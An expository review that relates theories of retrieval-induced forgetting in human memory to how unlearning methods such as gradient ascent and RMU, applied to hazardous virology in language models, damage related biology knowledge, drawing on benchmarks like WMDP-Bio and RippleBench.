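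The researchers also reversed the effect. Another group imagined the house too, but just before the test they spent three minutes answering questions about arriving at the laboratory and studying the words. In the replication, this group recalled 56% of the related words and 57% of the baseline words. With the original groups and the replications combined, the difference between the two procedures was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

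A larger experiment with 164 people used the ordinary recall practice. Participants saw one video clip with each category's words during study and a different clip during practice. At the test, half saw the practice clips for the practised categories and showed a clear loss, with a standardised effect of 0.72. The other half saw the study clips, and their loss was not statistically significant, at about 0.18 when calculated from the reported statistics. The study clips improved recall of the unpractised words in the practised categories but made little difference to recall of practised or baseline words.

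A video of a fire engine brought most of these memories back, which shouldn't have happened if suppression had permanently weakened them. But the experiment made context unusually prominent by pairing each category with its own clip and changing the clip before practice. It is good evidence that context can cause this pattern of loss, though weaker evidence that it does so in a standard experiment, which has no videos.

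### Whether a stronger rival causes more forgetting

The ratio rule seems to imply that the stronger people's memory of "orange" becomes, the more they should forget "lemon". The inhibition account predicts no such relationship. The rereading experiments seem to distinguish clearly between the two accounts, because rereading and recall practice can improve memory of the practised words equally, but only recall practice causes forgetting.

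Raaijmakers and Jakab showed that this reasoning has a gap. In most of these experiments, participants don't learn whether their answers during practice were right. Someone who recalls "orange" the first time will usually recall it the second and third times too, which makes that word very strong. Someone who fails at first keeps failing, and the word gets no stronger. Rereading strengthens every word by a moderate amount. Average recall of the practised words can therefore be the same after either method, even though recall practice has created a few much stronger rivals.

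A small calculation with the ratio rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose a cue has two words, an unpractised one of strength 1 and a practised one of strength 3, and people get five tries at reaching each word. They would recall the practised word 99.9% of the time and the unpractised one 76% of the time. If the practised word had a strength of 9 instead, its recall could hardly improve, but recall of the unpractised word would fall to 41%. An experimenter who looked only at recall of the practised words would conclude that the word of strength 3 and the word of strength 9 were equally strong. Raaijmakers and Jakab fitted a model of this kind exactly to the results from 2000 that were supposed to rule out interference.

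Another test is whether the people who benefit most from practice also forget most. Several studies have found almost no such relationship. In one, by Hulbert, Shivde and Anderson, the correlation was about 0.12 (zero means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Supporters of inhibition have cited this as evidence against interference.

Raaijmakers simulated 10,000 experiments with 32 people each to see what correlation an interference model would produce between the gain for practised words and the loss for related ones. The simulated people had no inhibition, and their results were realistic, with a gain of about 13 points and a loss of about 10 points. But the average correlation was only 0.02, and 6.4% of the experiments gave a significant correlation, barely more than the 5% expected by chance.

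The scoring hid the relationship between gain and loss. A person either recalls a word or doesn't, so with only 16 words of each type, luck has a large effect on the score. When Raaijmakers gave each simulated person a small advantage or disadvantage in learning and used the underlying probabilities instead of the scores, the correlation rose to 0.66. In a further simulation, he made gain and loss depend on each other perfectly, yet the scores correlated at only 0.125. That is almost exactly the correlation Hulbert and colleagues would have needed to find if interference explained all of the loss.

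 Their figure of 0.12 therefore fits pure interference as well as it fits pure inhibition.

Impossible cues are harder for interference to explain, because people forget related words without having recalled anything that could become a stronger rival. Hellerstedt and Johansson (2016), in *Competitive Semantic Memory Retrieval*, repeated this with 18 people while recording their brain activity, and also concluded that the loss doesn't depend on successful recall. Wrong answers could have come to mind and gained strength, which would fit interference, but that is a guess. The context account explains the loss more easily, because even a failed search changes a person's train of thought.

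### The case against inhibition, and the replies

In *Rethinking inhibition theory* (2013), Raaijmakers and Jakab offered other explanations for the main findings and argued that the theory is too loosely specified. Under the theory, weakly related words escape forgetting because they don't compete, and very similar words escape because they support each other. Without an independent measure of competition, a researcher can explain almost any result after the fact. Jakab and Raaijmakers had earlier tried to control competition directly by showing some words more often during study. Those words became stronger and should have needed more suppression, but people forgot them no more than the others.

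Supporters of inhibition reply that the evidence for it is broad. Hulbert and Anderson point to pooled results showing that rereading does little harm, strong competitors suffer more than weak ones, and the loss extends to new cues. Interference or context can explain each finding with an added assumption, while inhibition predicted all three. That is a fair point, although exceptions have accumulated too.

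Brain studies haven't settled whether inhibition causes the loss. Nair and Reddy describe an experiment that placed competing memories in different halves of the brain. A rhythm often linked to inhibition grew stronger on the competitor's side, and the increase predicted how much people forgot. They caution that this rhythm can also reflect other processes. *Stimulation of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex reduces conflict-induced forgetting* reports that stimulating a region involved in mental control reduced a similar kind of forgetting. The region therefore seems to contribute to the loss, but it could do so by suppressing memories or by changing how people search for them.

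*A retrieval-specific mechanism of adaptive forgetting in the mammalian brain* describes a different experiment, in which rats explored a new object after practice had ended. If a strong memory of the practised object blocks weaker ones during the memory test, it should also block the memory of the new object. Inhibition during practice could not have affected that memory, because the rats hadn't yet met the object. The researchers concluded that inhibition caused the forgetting. Their design tests blocking well but doesn't exclude the context account, since the rats met the new object closer to the memory test.

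### Why a half-remembered competitor may be most at risk

Norman, Newman and Detre (2007) built a simulated neural network in which forgetting results from ordinary learning. The network stores each memory as a pattern of active units, and related memories share some units. "Inhibition" in this model means a limit on how many units across the whole network can be active at once, not a decision to suppress a particular memory.

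Inhibition rises and falls in a regular cycle while the network recalls a target. When inhibition is high, poorly connected parts of the target become inactive, and the network strengthens their connections. When it is low, units belonging to a close competitor become active, and the network weakens theirs. If lemon becomes active only when inhibition is low, its connections weaken. A rare fruit such as guava may never become active, so its connections stay the same. Jonker and colleagues note that, unlike Anderson's account, this model predicts a loss under new cues only in certain conditions.

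According to *Phase separation of competing memories along the human hippocampal theta rhythm*, a very strong competitor, unlike a weaker one, can stay active even when inhibition is high. The network then strengthens the connections that the competitor shares with the target.

Ritvo and colleagues developed this idea in 2019 as the nonmonotonic plasticity hypothesis. "Nonmonotonic" means that the effect changes direction as activity rises. *A neural network model of differentiation and integration of competing memories* describes the pattern as a U shape:

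- With low activity, the competitor's connections don't change.
- With moderate activity, its connections to the shared units weaken, and the two memories become more distinct.
- With high activity, those connections strengthen, and the two memories become more alike.

This could explain why very similar or well-integrated items aren't forgotten. It also suggests another reading of the experiment by Chu and colleagues, in which distractible people didn't forget the strongest competitors. Those competitors may have stayed active enough to avoid being forgotten.

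Brain scans give the hypothesis some support. In *Competition between items in working memory leads to forgetting*, Lewis-Peacock and Norman (2014) had people switch their attention between two pictures and used the scans to estimate how strongly each was in mind. People later recognised the pictures less well when both had been about equally active than when the switch had been decisive. *Retrieval practice facilitates memory updating by enhancing and differentiating medial prefrontal cortex* found that a competitor's activity in a visual region of the brain during recall practice had a U-shaped relationship with its activity there at the final test. *Increasing stimulus similarity drives nonmonotonic representational change in hippocampus* reports a similar change of direction as items become more alike.

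The hypothesis shares a weakness with inhibition theory. Nobody knows in advance how much activity counts as moderate, so researchers can often fit a result to the curve after seeing it. The evidence is better where researchers vary similarity in small steps and look for the dip.

### Whether the loss can be undone or avoided

If interference is the cause, the forgotten words are intact and a better cue should recover them. Strengthening the neighbours along with the target should also prevent the loss. In the earlier example, raising lemon and banana to 3, the same as orange, would return each word to a 1/3 chance. This fits Storm and colleagues' finding that occasionally showing people the unpractised words removed the forgetting. The ratio rule also implies that weakening one item helps the others. If orange fell to zero, lemon and banana would each have a 1/2 chance. Relative strength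 alone therefore can't explain why removing knowledge from a language model would damage related knowledge.

The context account gives the most reason to expect recovery, because three minutes of questions about the study phase removed the loss. Avoiding a change of context between learning and practice should prevent the loss entirely.

If inhibition is the cause, a new cue won't help, and the person may have to relearn the word or wait for the suppression to fade. Prevention would mean reducing competition before practice. Kliegl and Bäuml found that people who first recalled everything they had studied showed no forgetting after practising only some of it. Hulbert and Anderson's participants had also recalled the original pairs beforehand, one at a time, but still forgot them. Hulbert and Anderson suspect that recalling a whole category protects people because it helps them connect the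 words.

Under the nonmonotonic hypothesis, the connections have really changed, so recovery would again require new learning. Related memories would be most at risk if they became partly active during practice, and safe if they stayed inactive or became fully active.

These mechanisms can also operate together, and even Jonker and colleagues think more than one probably does. If so, a better cue would bring back some of the forgotten words, and the person would have to relearn the rest.

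## How unlearning after training reaches related knowledge

Unlearning can damage related knowledge in a neural network because the same weights contribute to many answers. Changing a weight to spoil one answer usually changes others too. If memories only competed for the same cue, weakening one would instead help the others. How far the damage spreads depends on the unlearning method and on how much the benign material has in common with the forget set.

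### Catastrophic interference

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 sums involving the number one, such as 1 + 5, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it only on sums involving two. After one round of these, it could no longer answer the old sums properly. It did worse even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which appeared in both sets. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference.

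McCloskey and Cohen also simulated an experiment in which people learn a list of word pairs and then learn new partners for the same cues, such as moss–north and then moss–damp. People still remembered about half of the first list after practicing the second, but after the same amount of practice the network got almost none of it right. The network learned both lists well when the two were mixed during training.

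Later researchers traced the loss mainly to overlap inside the network. If two inputs activate many of the same units, learning about one changes weights that the other depends on. Some tried to reduce the overlap. Others used rehearsal, which means retraining the network on old material while it learns the new. A retain set serves the same purpose in unlearning, but protecting the old knowledge is harder there because the update has to destroy other knowledge that uses the same weights.

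### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent changes the minus sign in the ordinary training rule to a plus:

new weights = old weights + η × (gradient of the loss on the forget set)

Here η is the step size. Each step makes the unwanted text less probable. The loss keeps rising as the text's probability approaches zero, so the procedure has no natural end and someone has to decide when to stop.

A step on the forget set also changes the loss on benign text. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, analyse this with a standard approximation for small steps. For gradient ascent it becomes

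change in benign loss ≈ η × (g_f · g_r)

where g_f is the gradient for the forget set and g_r the gradient for the benign text. The dot between them stands for the dot product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight, then add up the results.

Suppose a model has only three weights, with forget gradient g_f = (2, 1, 0) and benign gradient g_r = (1, 0, 3). Their dot product is 2, so a step of size 0.01 along g_f raises the forget loss by about 0.05 and the benign loss by about 0.02. All of the benign increase comes from the first weight, the only one that affects both losses. If the benign gradient had −1 in that position, the same step would lower the benign loss by about 0.02. Whether changing shared weights harms benign knowledge therefore depends on whether the two gradients point in the same direction on those weights.

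Developers usually add a term to protect the retain set. A common version, gradient difference, looks for weights that minimise

retain loss − ρ × forget loss

where ρ sets how hard the method pushes on the forget set. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, worked out how far the result ends up from a model retrained without the forget set. They obtained an exact formula for linear regression. With a single forget example, the gap on a retained example is proportional to s/(1 − s), where s rises in proportion to ρ and has to stay below 1. At s = 0.3 this factor is 0.43, and at s = 0.9 it is 9. Pushing three times as hard therefore makes the gap 21 times as large, despite the term that protects the retain set.

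*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradient ascent is bound to go wrong when the forget set is a random sample of the training data. A model that has never seen those examples should do about as well on them as on any new data. With 1,000 deleted examples, the paper's bound implies that the chance of a gap of 5 percentage points or more between the two is at most 1.3%. A model that does badly on the deleted examples therefore differs from one retrained without them, and it will tend to do badly on new data too.

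Hazardous virology is far from a random sample of a model's training text, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that ordinary correlations between the forget set and the retain set can be enough to make unlearning fail. In logistic regression, they combined gradient ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set. For some sizes of forget set, the resulting model was further than the original from a model retrained without the forget set.

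They also tested image classifiers. Most runs either left the model nearly unchanged or badly damaged it. In some runs, the model seemed to unlearn ten random images, but only with the right step size and stopping point, which a developer couldn't have identified without a retrained model for comparison.

Distance from a retrained model is the right measure for a privacy request. It suits biosecurity less well, because a developer would be happy with a model that knew less about weapons than a retrained one. In that case, only the gap on benign material counts as harm.

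### Why the closest examples lose most

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) worked out how this harm depends on similarity. They also began with linear regression, which describes each example by a list of numbers and predicts a value by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results. The overlap between two examples is the dot product of their lists. If both lists, treated as vectors, have length 1, the overlap runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the examples have nothing in common.

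They took a model trained on all the data, applied gradient ascent to one example, and compared its squared error on a retained example with that of a retrained model:

extra loss ≈ overlap² × c × σ²

Here σ² is the amount of noise in the data. The factor c depends on the deleted example, the step size and the number of steps, but not on the retained example. The approximation improves as the dataset grows.

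A retained example with an overlap of 0.9 has nine times as much extra loss as one with an overlap of 0.3, because the extra loss is proportional to the square of the overlap (0.81 versus 0.09).

The square arises because each step shifts the model's prediction for the retained example in proportion to the overlap. The shift is about as likely to reduce the model's existing error on that example as to increase it. These effects cancel on average, leaving only the square of the shift.

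The number of steps, T, also matters a great deal. If the deleted example has length 1, then c = ((1 + 2η)^T − 1)². With η = 0.05, c is about 2.5 after 10 steps and 33 after 20. The close retained example still loses nine times as much as the distant one, but the distant one has lost more after 20 steps than the close one had after 10. Forceful unlearning can therefore seriously damage subjects that are only loosely related to the deleted one.

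A language model is much more complicated than linear regression, but Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern in neural networks that classify images. When they used gradient ascent to remove the digit 9, accuracy fell most for the digits that the network represented as most similar to a 9. They also deleted half of the couch pictures from the training data of a network that recognises 100 kinds of object, and compared gradient ascent with retraining:

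| Pictures | Accuracy after retraining | Accuracy after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| All test pictures | 72.1% | 69.6% |
| New couches | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Couches to keep | 99.7% | 66.6% |
| Couches to forget | 47.4% | 68.6% |

Gradient ascent lowered the network's overall score by 2.5 points, but its score on the couches it was supposed to keep fell by 33 points, a loss that the overall score alone would not reveal. It damaged recognition of those couches about as much as recognition of the couches the network was supposed to forget. Even so, the network still recognised more of the couches it was supposed to forget than a retrained network would.

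Simple overlap is less informative when the method also trains on a retain set, because in Zhao and colleagues' formulas overlap then matters less in directions that the retained data already strongly constrain. They tested a score based on this idea using a language model with about a billion weights and a benchmark of invented facts. The score partly predicted which retained questions unlearning would disturb most, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49 (1 would be a perfect ranking), but it did no better than simpler measures such as the model's loss on each question. The geometry seems to matter in language models too, but nobody can yet use it to predict how much unlearning will affect a given question.

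### What training on retained data repairs

Further training on the retain set can repair the damage on the retained examples but leave it on similar examples that the model hasn't seen. Dolgova and Stich proved this for random-label unlearning, which trains the model towards random answers on the forget set instead of raising the loss on it. Their proof applies to logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no questions, when there are at least as many features as examples.

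A case with two features shows how unlearning reaches related knowledge. The retained example has features (1, 0) and the deleted one has (0.6, 0.8). The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A score of 2 means an 88% probability of "yes", and a score of 0 means 50%.

A model retrained on the retained example alone might have weights of 2 and 0. The second weight stays at zero because the retained example gives it nothing to learn from. Random labels push the score of the deleted example towards zero. The unlearned model can satisfy both demands with weights of 2 and −1.5:

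retained example: (2 × 1) − (1.5 × 0) = 2

deleted example: (2 × 0.6) − (1.5 × 0.8) = 0

The retained example looks unharmed, but the unlearned model does worse on a new example with features (0.8, 0.6), for which "yes" is also the right answer. The retrained model gives this example a score of 1.6, or an 83% probability of "yes". The unlearned model gives it 0.7, or 67%. More training on the retained example can't repair this, because its second feature is zero, so it has no effect on the second weight.

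A developer could similarly train a model until it answered every question in a set of immunology questions correctly, without fully restoring its answers to other immunology questions. The proof doesn't cover gradient ascent, but the same weakness probably affects other methods, because a retain set can correct only the changes that affect its own examples. A more varied retain set should leave less damage uncorrected. In the example, adding a retained case that used the second feature would have exposed the problem.

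Part of the damage comes from the answers the method imposes on the forget set. The retrained model in the example would still give the deleted case a score of 1.2, or 77%, because it generalises from the retained one. Random labels force this down to 50%. When Dolgova and Stich replaced the random labels with the predictions of a small network trained on similar retained pictures, accuracy on the retained couches was 97.4%. This solution is good for deleting personal data but suits hazardous knowledge less well, since a developer may want the model to fail even where general biology would lead it to the right answer.

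### RMU

RMU changes the model's internal representations and doesn't directly target its answers. Li and colleagues defined it with two losses:

forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

M_updated(t) is the representation of token t at one chosen layer of the model undergoing unlearning, and M_frozen(t) is its representation at the same layer of an unchanged copy. The double bars with a square mean squared distance. The method picks a random direction u once, at the start, and the number c sets how far along it to push. Training then minimises

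forget loss + α × retain loss

where α sets how much weight to give to preservation. The first part drives the representations of hazardous text towards a single arbitrary point, usually much larger than normal activity, which makes them hard for later layers to use. The second part holds the representations of benign text where they were. Li and colleagues adjusted only the chosen layer and the two before it. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a fixed target, so its forget loss can't run away to infinity.

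The forget loss applies to every token in the forget set, whether or not it conveys anything dangerous. For biology, the forget set consisted of the research papers that the WMDP-Bio questions were based on. These papers also contain common words, standard laboratory methods and much ordinary biology.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) splits RMU's forget loss into two parts: the squared distance from the average representation to the target, and the spread of the representations around their average. If two tokens had the values 2 and 4 and the target was 10, the loss would be 50, with 49 from the distance and 1 from the spread. Because RMU minimises both parts, it erases the differences between the tokens of a forget-set paper, including differences that carry only benign information. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) also criticises RMU for being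 non-selective.

A token's representation depends on the text before it, so RMU can scramble the representation of "antibody" in a virology paper and leave it intact in an encyclopaedia article. An immunology exam question falls somewhere between the two, and neither of RMU's losses specifies how to treat it. Li and colleagues had prepared a retain set of general biology, but they used Wikipedia text instead because RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets were clearly different. When the sets were similar, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to lose. Li and colleagues concede that with the Wikipedia retain set RMU "cannot determine exactly what knowledge to unlearn and retain", and it did damage the model's knowledge of introductory virology.

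*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) proves that if a weight update shifts the representation of one input, it also shifts those of sufficiently similar inputs, so any unlearning method that moves representations cannot avoid some spread to nearby inputs. The guaranteed minimum shift shrinks with distance. For example, if the original input moves by 2 units and that minimum falls by 4 for each unit of distance, an input 0.25 units away must move by at least 1, while one more than 0.5 units away need not move at all. This applies to any small update to a smooth network, including ordinary training. The result doesn't establish that a real immunology question is close enough for the guarantee to apply, or that the model would answer it wrongly after the shift.

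Shared vocabulary can extend the damage to less closely related questions. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that a single token from the forget set can disrupt an unlearned model's answer to an otherwise benign question. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave in unintended ways. During unlearning, the model learns to associate forget-set tokens with scrambled representations, and the association carries over when those tokens appear elsewhere. This is a serious problem for biology because questions about vaccines and weapons may use many of the same terms.

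Dang and colleagues also argue that RMU and methods based on gradient ascent do much the same thing, because randomly disturbing a representation raises the model's loss on average. Their derivation assumes a small disturbance with no preferred direction, but RMU makes a large one in a fixed direction, so the equivalence is loose. Still, the argument suggests that a method that avoids gradient ascent can have the same side effects.

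### When a small update has to do harm

A better method might avoid damage that gradient ascent and RMU cause. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that along any single direction in which the forget and retain objectives conflict, a small step that helps one must harm the other. But a model with billions of weights can change in a vast number of directions, so a developer could combine a step that harms one objective with a step in another direction that helps it.

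Chen and colleagues worked out when no such combination exists. They consider an update of length at most R that must raise the average forget loss by at least Q. They then ask how low the change in average retained loss can be. The answer depends on the dot product of the two gradients, κ = g_f · g_r. To a first approximation, some harm is unavoidable exactly when κ is greater than

κ₂ = √((‖g_r‖‖g_f‖)² − Q²‖g_r‖²/R²)

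where ‖g_r‖ and ‖g_f‖ are the lengths of the gradients. Unless the gradients are opposed strongly enough for ordinary training on the retain set to achieve the required forgetting by itself, the lowest possible change in retained loss is

κQ/‖g_f‖² − ‖g_r⊥‖ × √(R² − Q²/‖g_f‖²)

Here g_r⊥ is the part of the retain gradient perpendicular to the forget gradient. The first term is the effect on the retained loss of moving far enough along the forget gradient to achieve the required forgetting. The second is the most the update can lower the retained loss by also moving perpendicular to the forget gradient, which doesn't affect the forget loss.

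Suppose both gradients have length 1, R is 1 and Q is 0.6. Then κ₂ = √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, and the lowest change in retained loss is 0.6κ − 0.8√(1 − κ²):

| κ | Angle between gradients | Lowest change in retained loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | 60° | −0.39 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0 |
| 0.9 | 26° | +0.19 |
| 1 | 0° | +0.60 |

At κ = 0.5 the gradients partly agree, so raising the forget loss by gradient ascent alone would raise the retained loss by 0.3. That movement has a length of 0.6, so the update can also move 0.8 sideways, at right angles to the forget gradient, and still have a total length of 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The sideways movement lowers the retained loss by 0.69, which more than offsets the increase. At κ = 0.9, too little of the retain gradient points sideways, and every update that meets the requirement raises the retained loss.

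Chen and colleagues found that κ rose as the forget and retain sets became more alike. When they made the two sets of pictures more similar in stages, the correlation between κ and the degree of mixing was about 0.99. In a language model with 7 billion weights, κ averaged 0.00061 when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forget set and 0.00040 when it didn't. The absolute values depend on how the researchers scaled the gradients, so only the comparison means much. In the image experiments, κ also increased as unlearning went on, so the first steps may not harm retained knowledge even if later ones do.

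The theorem doesn't prove that removing hazardous virology must damage immunology. If the developer asks for less forgetting per step and keeps R the same, κ₂ rises towards its maximum. With Q = 0.1 in the example, κ₂ is 0.995, so harm is unavoidable only if the gradients are within about 6 degrees of each other. That angle shrinks to zero as Q does. But both gradients change after every step, and the theorem doesn't show whether a long series of harmless steps can remove the hazardous knowledge.

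The approximation also ignores curvature, which is how the gradient changes during a step. Chen and colleagues estimate the error at under 1% for the small steps they used, but that estimate assumes a step straight down an example's own gradient. When the direct effects nearly cancel, curvature can account for most of the damage. This happens in Dolgova and Stich's linear regression, where the gradient dot product averages close to zero but the damage to the retained example is still proportional to the squared overlap.

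In a second version of the theorem, Chen and colleagues include the curvature of the retained loss and drop the limit on the size of the update. If that loss curves equally in every direction, with strength λ, and both gradients have length 1, harm is unavoidable when κ exceeds 1 − λQ. With Q = 0.6, this threshold is 0.7 for λ = 0.5 and −0.2 for λ = 2, so strong curvature can make harm unavoidable even when the gradients point in somewhat opposite directions.

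Both versions concern the average loss over the retain set, which can fall even when the loss on a small subject rises sharply. Suppose a retain set has 1,000 questions and 10 of them are about immunology. If the loss rises by 1 on each of those and falls by 0.02 on each of the others, the average falls by about 0.01. By the theorem's standard, this update would be harmless, yet a rise of 1 in the loss can reduce the probability of a correct answer from 90% to 33%. Calculating κ for the immunology questions alone could reveal the conflict, but only for questions the developer had thought to include.

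## How much biology is lost when hazardous virology is unlearned

When Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024, the models they unlearned kept almost all of their general knowledge but lost most of their virology. The researchers removed hazardous biology and hazardous cybersecurity together from three open models. This table gives the percentage of right answers before and after:

| Model | WMDP-Bio | All of MMLU | College biology | Virology |
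|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

After unlearning, Zephyr and Yi did no better on MMLU's virology questions than the 25% expected from guessing. Zephyr lost 84% of its above-chance score on the hazardous questions and 97% on ordinary virology. Mixtral lost a similar share on the hazardous questions (82%) but less on ordinary virology (63%). Given the errors Gema and colleagues found in MMLU's virology questions, Yi's original 57% was about as high as the leading models of the time scored, so Yi probably knew the subject well before unlearning.

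The same thing happened in computing. Scores on computer security fell by 20 to 38 points, while scores on college computer science fell by at most 6, and Mixtral's rose by 3. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU "unlearns too much". RMU was still clearly better than the three older methods they tried on Zephyr. One of these, SSD, left Zephyr with 50.2% on WMDP-Bio and cut its college biology score from 68.1% to 46.5%.

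### Loss at different distances from the target

MMLU tests virology and college biology but little in between. Rinberg and colleagues built a benchmark, RippleBench, to fill that gap. They used a language model to assign each WMDP-Bio question to a topic, which gave 584 topics. For each topic, a search program ranked the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles, and the rank served as the distance from the target. Language models then extracted facts from each article and turned them into five multiple-choice questions. This produced 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics.

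For the topic "influenza B virus", the ranking looks roughly like this:

| Rank | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | herd immunity, immunoglobulin E, DNA sequencing |
| over 500 | lists of films, a cyberattack on the British Library |

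The ranks are only a rough guide. Wikipedia has so many articles on influenza that the 400th may still be closely related, whereas in a thinly covered field the 50th may be off the subject. The researchers asked online workers which of two articles was closer to a topic. The workers agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time when one article was in the top 10 and the other was far down the list, but no more often than chance when both were far down.

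Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using models that other researchers had already unlearned and released. Every method reduced accuracy most on the topics nearest the target. The loss generally shrank with distance from the target, but some remained beyond rank 50.

The methods differed mainly in how much overall damage they did. Gradient difference and TAR, which trains a model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge, did the most. Both cut accuracy on topics near the target by more than 25% relative to the original model, and both lowered accuracy at every distance. RR and PB&J, which alter the model's internal representations, did less damage near the target and left accuracy on distant topics almost unchanged. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that lacks knowledge of the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly as topics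 got further from the target.

The methods that removed the most knowledge close to the target usually also did the most damage to knowledge far from it. This held when the researchers compared ranks 1, 50 and 500 at eight stages of unlearning. With RMU, accuracy fell at each stage. With ELM, it fell sharply and then partly recovered, so the result can depend on when a developer stops as well as on the method.

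The researchers repeated the ELM test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and the RMU test on Zephyr-7B. The ELM curves were nearly identical across models, which suggests that the spread depends more on the method than on the model. This gives some support for generalising from the results, although Yi-34B was the only model in the comparison with more than 8 billion weights.

Some of the apparent damage in the long tail of the curves may be damage to close neighbours of other targets, because the same article can be close to one target and far from another. The questions appear about 2.7 million times in the analysis, or nearly eight times each, at various distances. Herd immunity, for example, might rank 300th for influenza B and 5th for some vaccine topic. Its loss would then count at both distances, even if unlearning the vaccine topic caused all of it. Counting each article only at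 its shortest distance, an option Rinberg and colleagues mention, would help to settle this.

*PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026), which does not have this problem, also found damage to distant subjects. The study sorted Wikipedia passages into ten separate subject areas and drew 100 forget sets from them, each with 50 passages. It unlearned each set separately, then tested the model on the forget set, on other passages from the same area and on passages from the other nine areas. It did not test the unlearning of hazardous virology.

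The study mainly measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity averaged 5.2 times its original level on the forget set, 3.8 times on passages about the same subject and 2.4 times on passages about other subjects. Loss therefore rose by roughly 1.6, 1.3 and 0.9, so the increase on other subjects was more than half the increase on the passages the method was supposed to remove.

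Gradient ascent is a harsh test because this version used no retain set. Su and colleagues tried two gentler methods, NPO and UNDIAL. NPO treats the forget set as examples of bad answers, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions with the unwanted tokens made less likely. The order of the losses stayed the same. Perplexity on the forget set rose by only 5% to 65%, so these methods did less damage partly because they removed less.

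The researchers could partly predict the damage. The best single predictor was the distance between the forget set and the test passages in a standard numerical representation of their meaning. For subjects left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, though it was only 0.54 to 0.59 in a follow-up experiment on Llama in the same paper. Even the less accurate predictions could help a developer decide which subjects to add to the retain set before spending money on unlearning.

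### The gap between WMDP-Bio and its neighbours

The same experiments suggest that unlearning can be too narrow as well as too broad. Rinberg and colleagues found that the unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on new questions about the most closely related topics. They call this the "bomb next door" and conclude that WMDP-Bio scores overstate how much a model has forgotten. Their main explanation is that unlearning suppresses particular ways of expressing the knowledge but leaves much of the underlying concept intact.

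That may be right, but the gap could have other causes. Experts wrote the WMDP-Bio questions about specialised research, whereas the new questions cover facts in an encyclopaedia. A model could lose the specialised knowledge and keep the basics, which is what a developer would want. The researchers point out that the quality of their questions didn't decline with distance, but they compared the new questions only with each other.

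The retain set may also have affected the scores. The original RMU used Wikipedia text to protect general knowledge, and RippleBench draws its questions from Wikipedia. If the models in the experiment had a similar retain set, they would probably do better on these questions than on questions about the same biology drawn from textbooks or research papers. This could help explain why virology scores collapsed on MMLU but scores on the nearest topics held up relatively well on RippleBench.

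The gap is harder to interpret because the correct answer is C in 44% of the questions, B in 38%, A in 10% and D in 8%. A model that always chose C would score 44%, while one that always chose D would score 8%. On a balanced test, both would score 25%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the imbalance doesn't affect comparisons between the original and unlearned models because both answer the same questions. This would be true if unlearning never changed which letter a model tends to choose when guessing, but a method that scrambles internal activity could easily have that effect.

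RMU had a similar effect on the private WMDP questions, which also suggests that its effect isn't very narrow. Li and colleagues designed the method to work without seeing any of the test questions, so it can't have trained the model to fail on their exact wording. Unlearning most likely lowers performance on other expert questions about similar material, but less so on general questions about the same subjects.

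### What multiple-choice scores miss

An average over many subjects hides most of a loss in one of them, such as Zephyr's 26.5-point fall in virology. Multiple-choice questions can also hide damage within a single subject. The usual procedure takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Suppose the model originally gave the right letter a probability of 90%, and after unlearning it gives that letter 40% and each of the others 20%. It has become much less certain, but its score is the same. In an ordinary conversation, the model also wouldn't have the four options to help it, and would need to produce a whole explanation.

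SCRUB, one of the older methods in the 2024 experiments, lowered Zephyr's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU only from 58.1% to 51.2%, but left the model hardly able to hold a conversation. Its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates a model's replies in conversation out of 10, fell from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU didn't cause this general damage, since Zephyr still scored 7.10 after it.

Su and colleagues found a milder version of the same discrepancy when they wrote quiz questions about their Wikipedia passages. After gradient ascent, accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget sets, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on other subjects, even though perplexity on those other subjects had more than doubled. Perplexity has the opposite weakness, because it can rise when a model still knows the facts in a passage and has only become worse at predicting its wording. The real loss of usable knowledge is probably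 somewhere between the two estimates.

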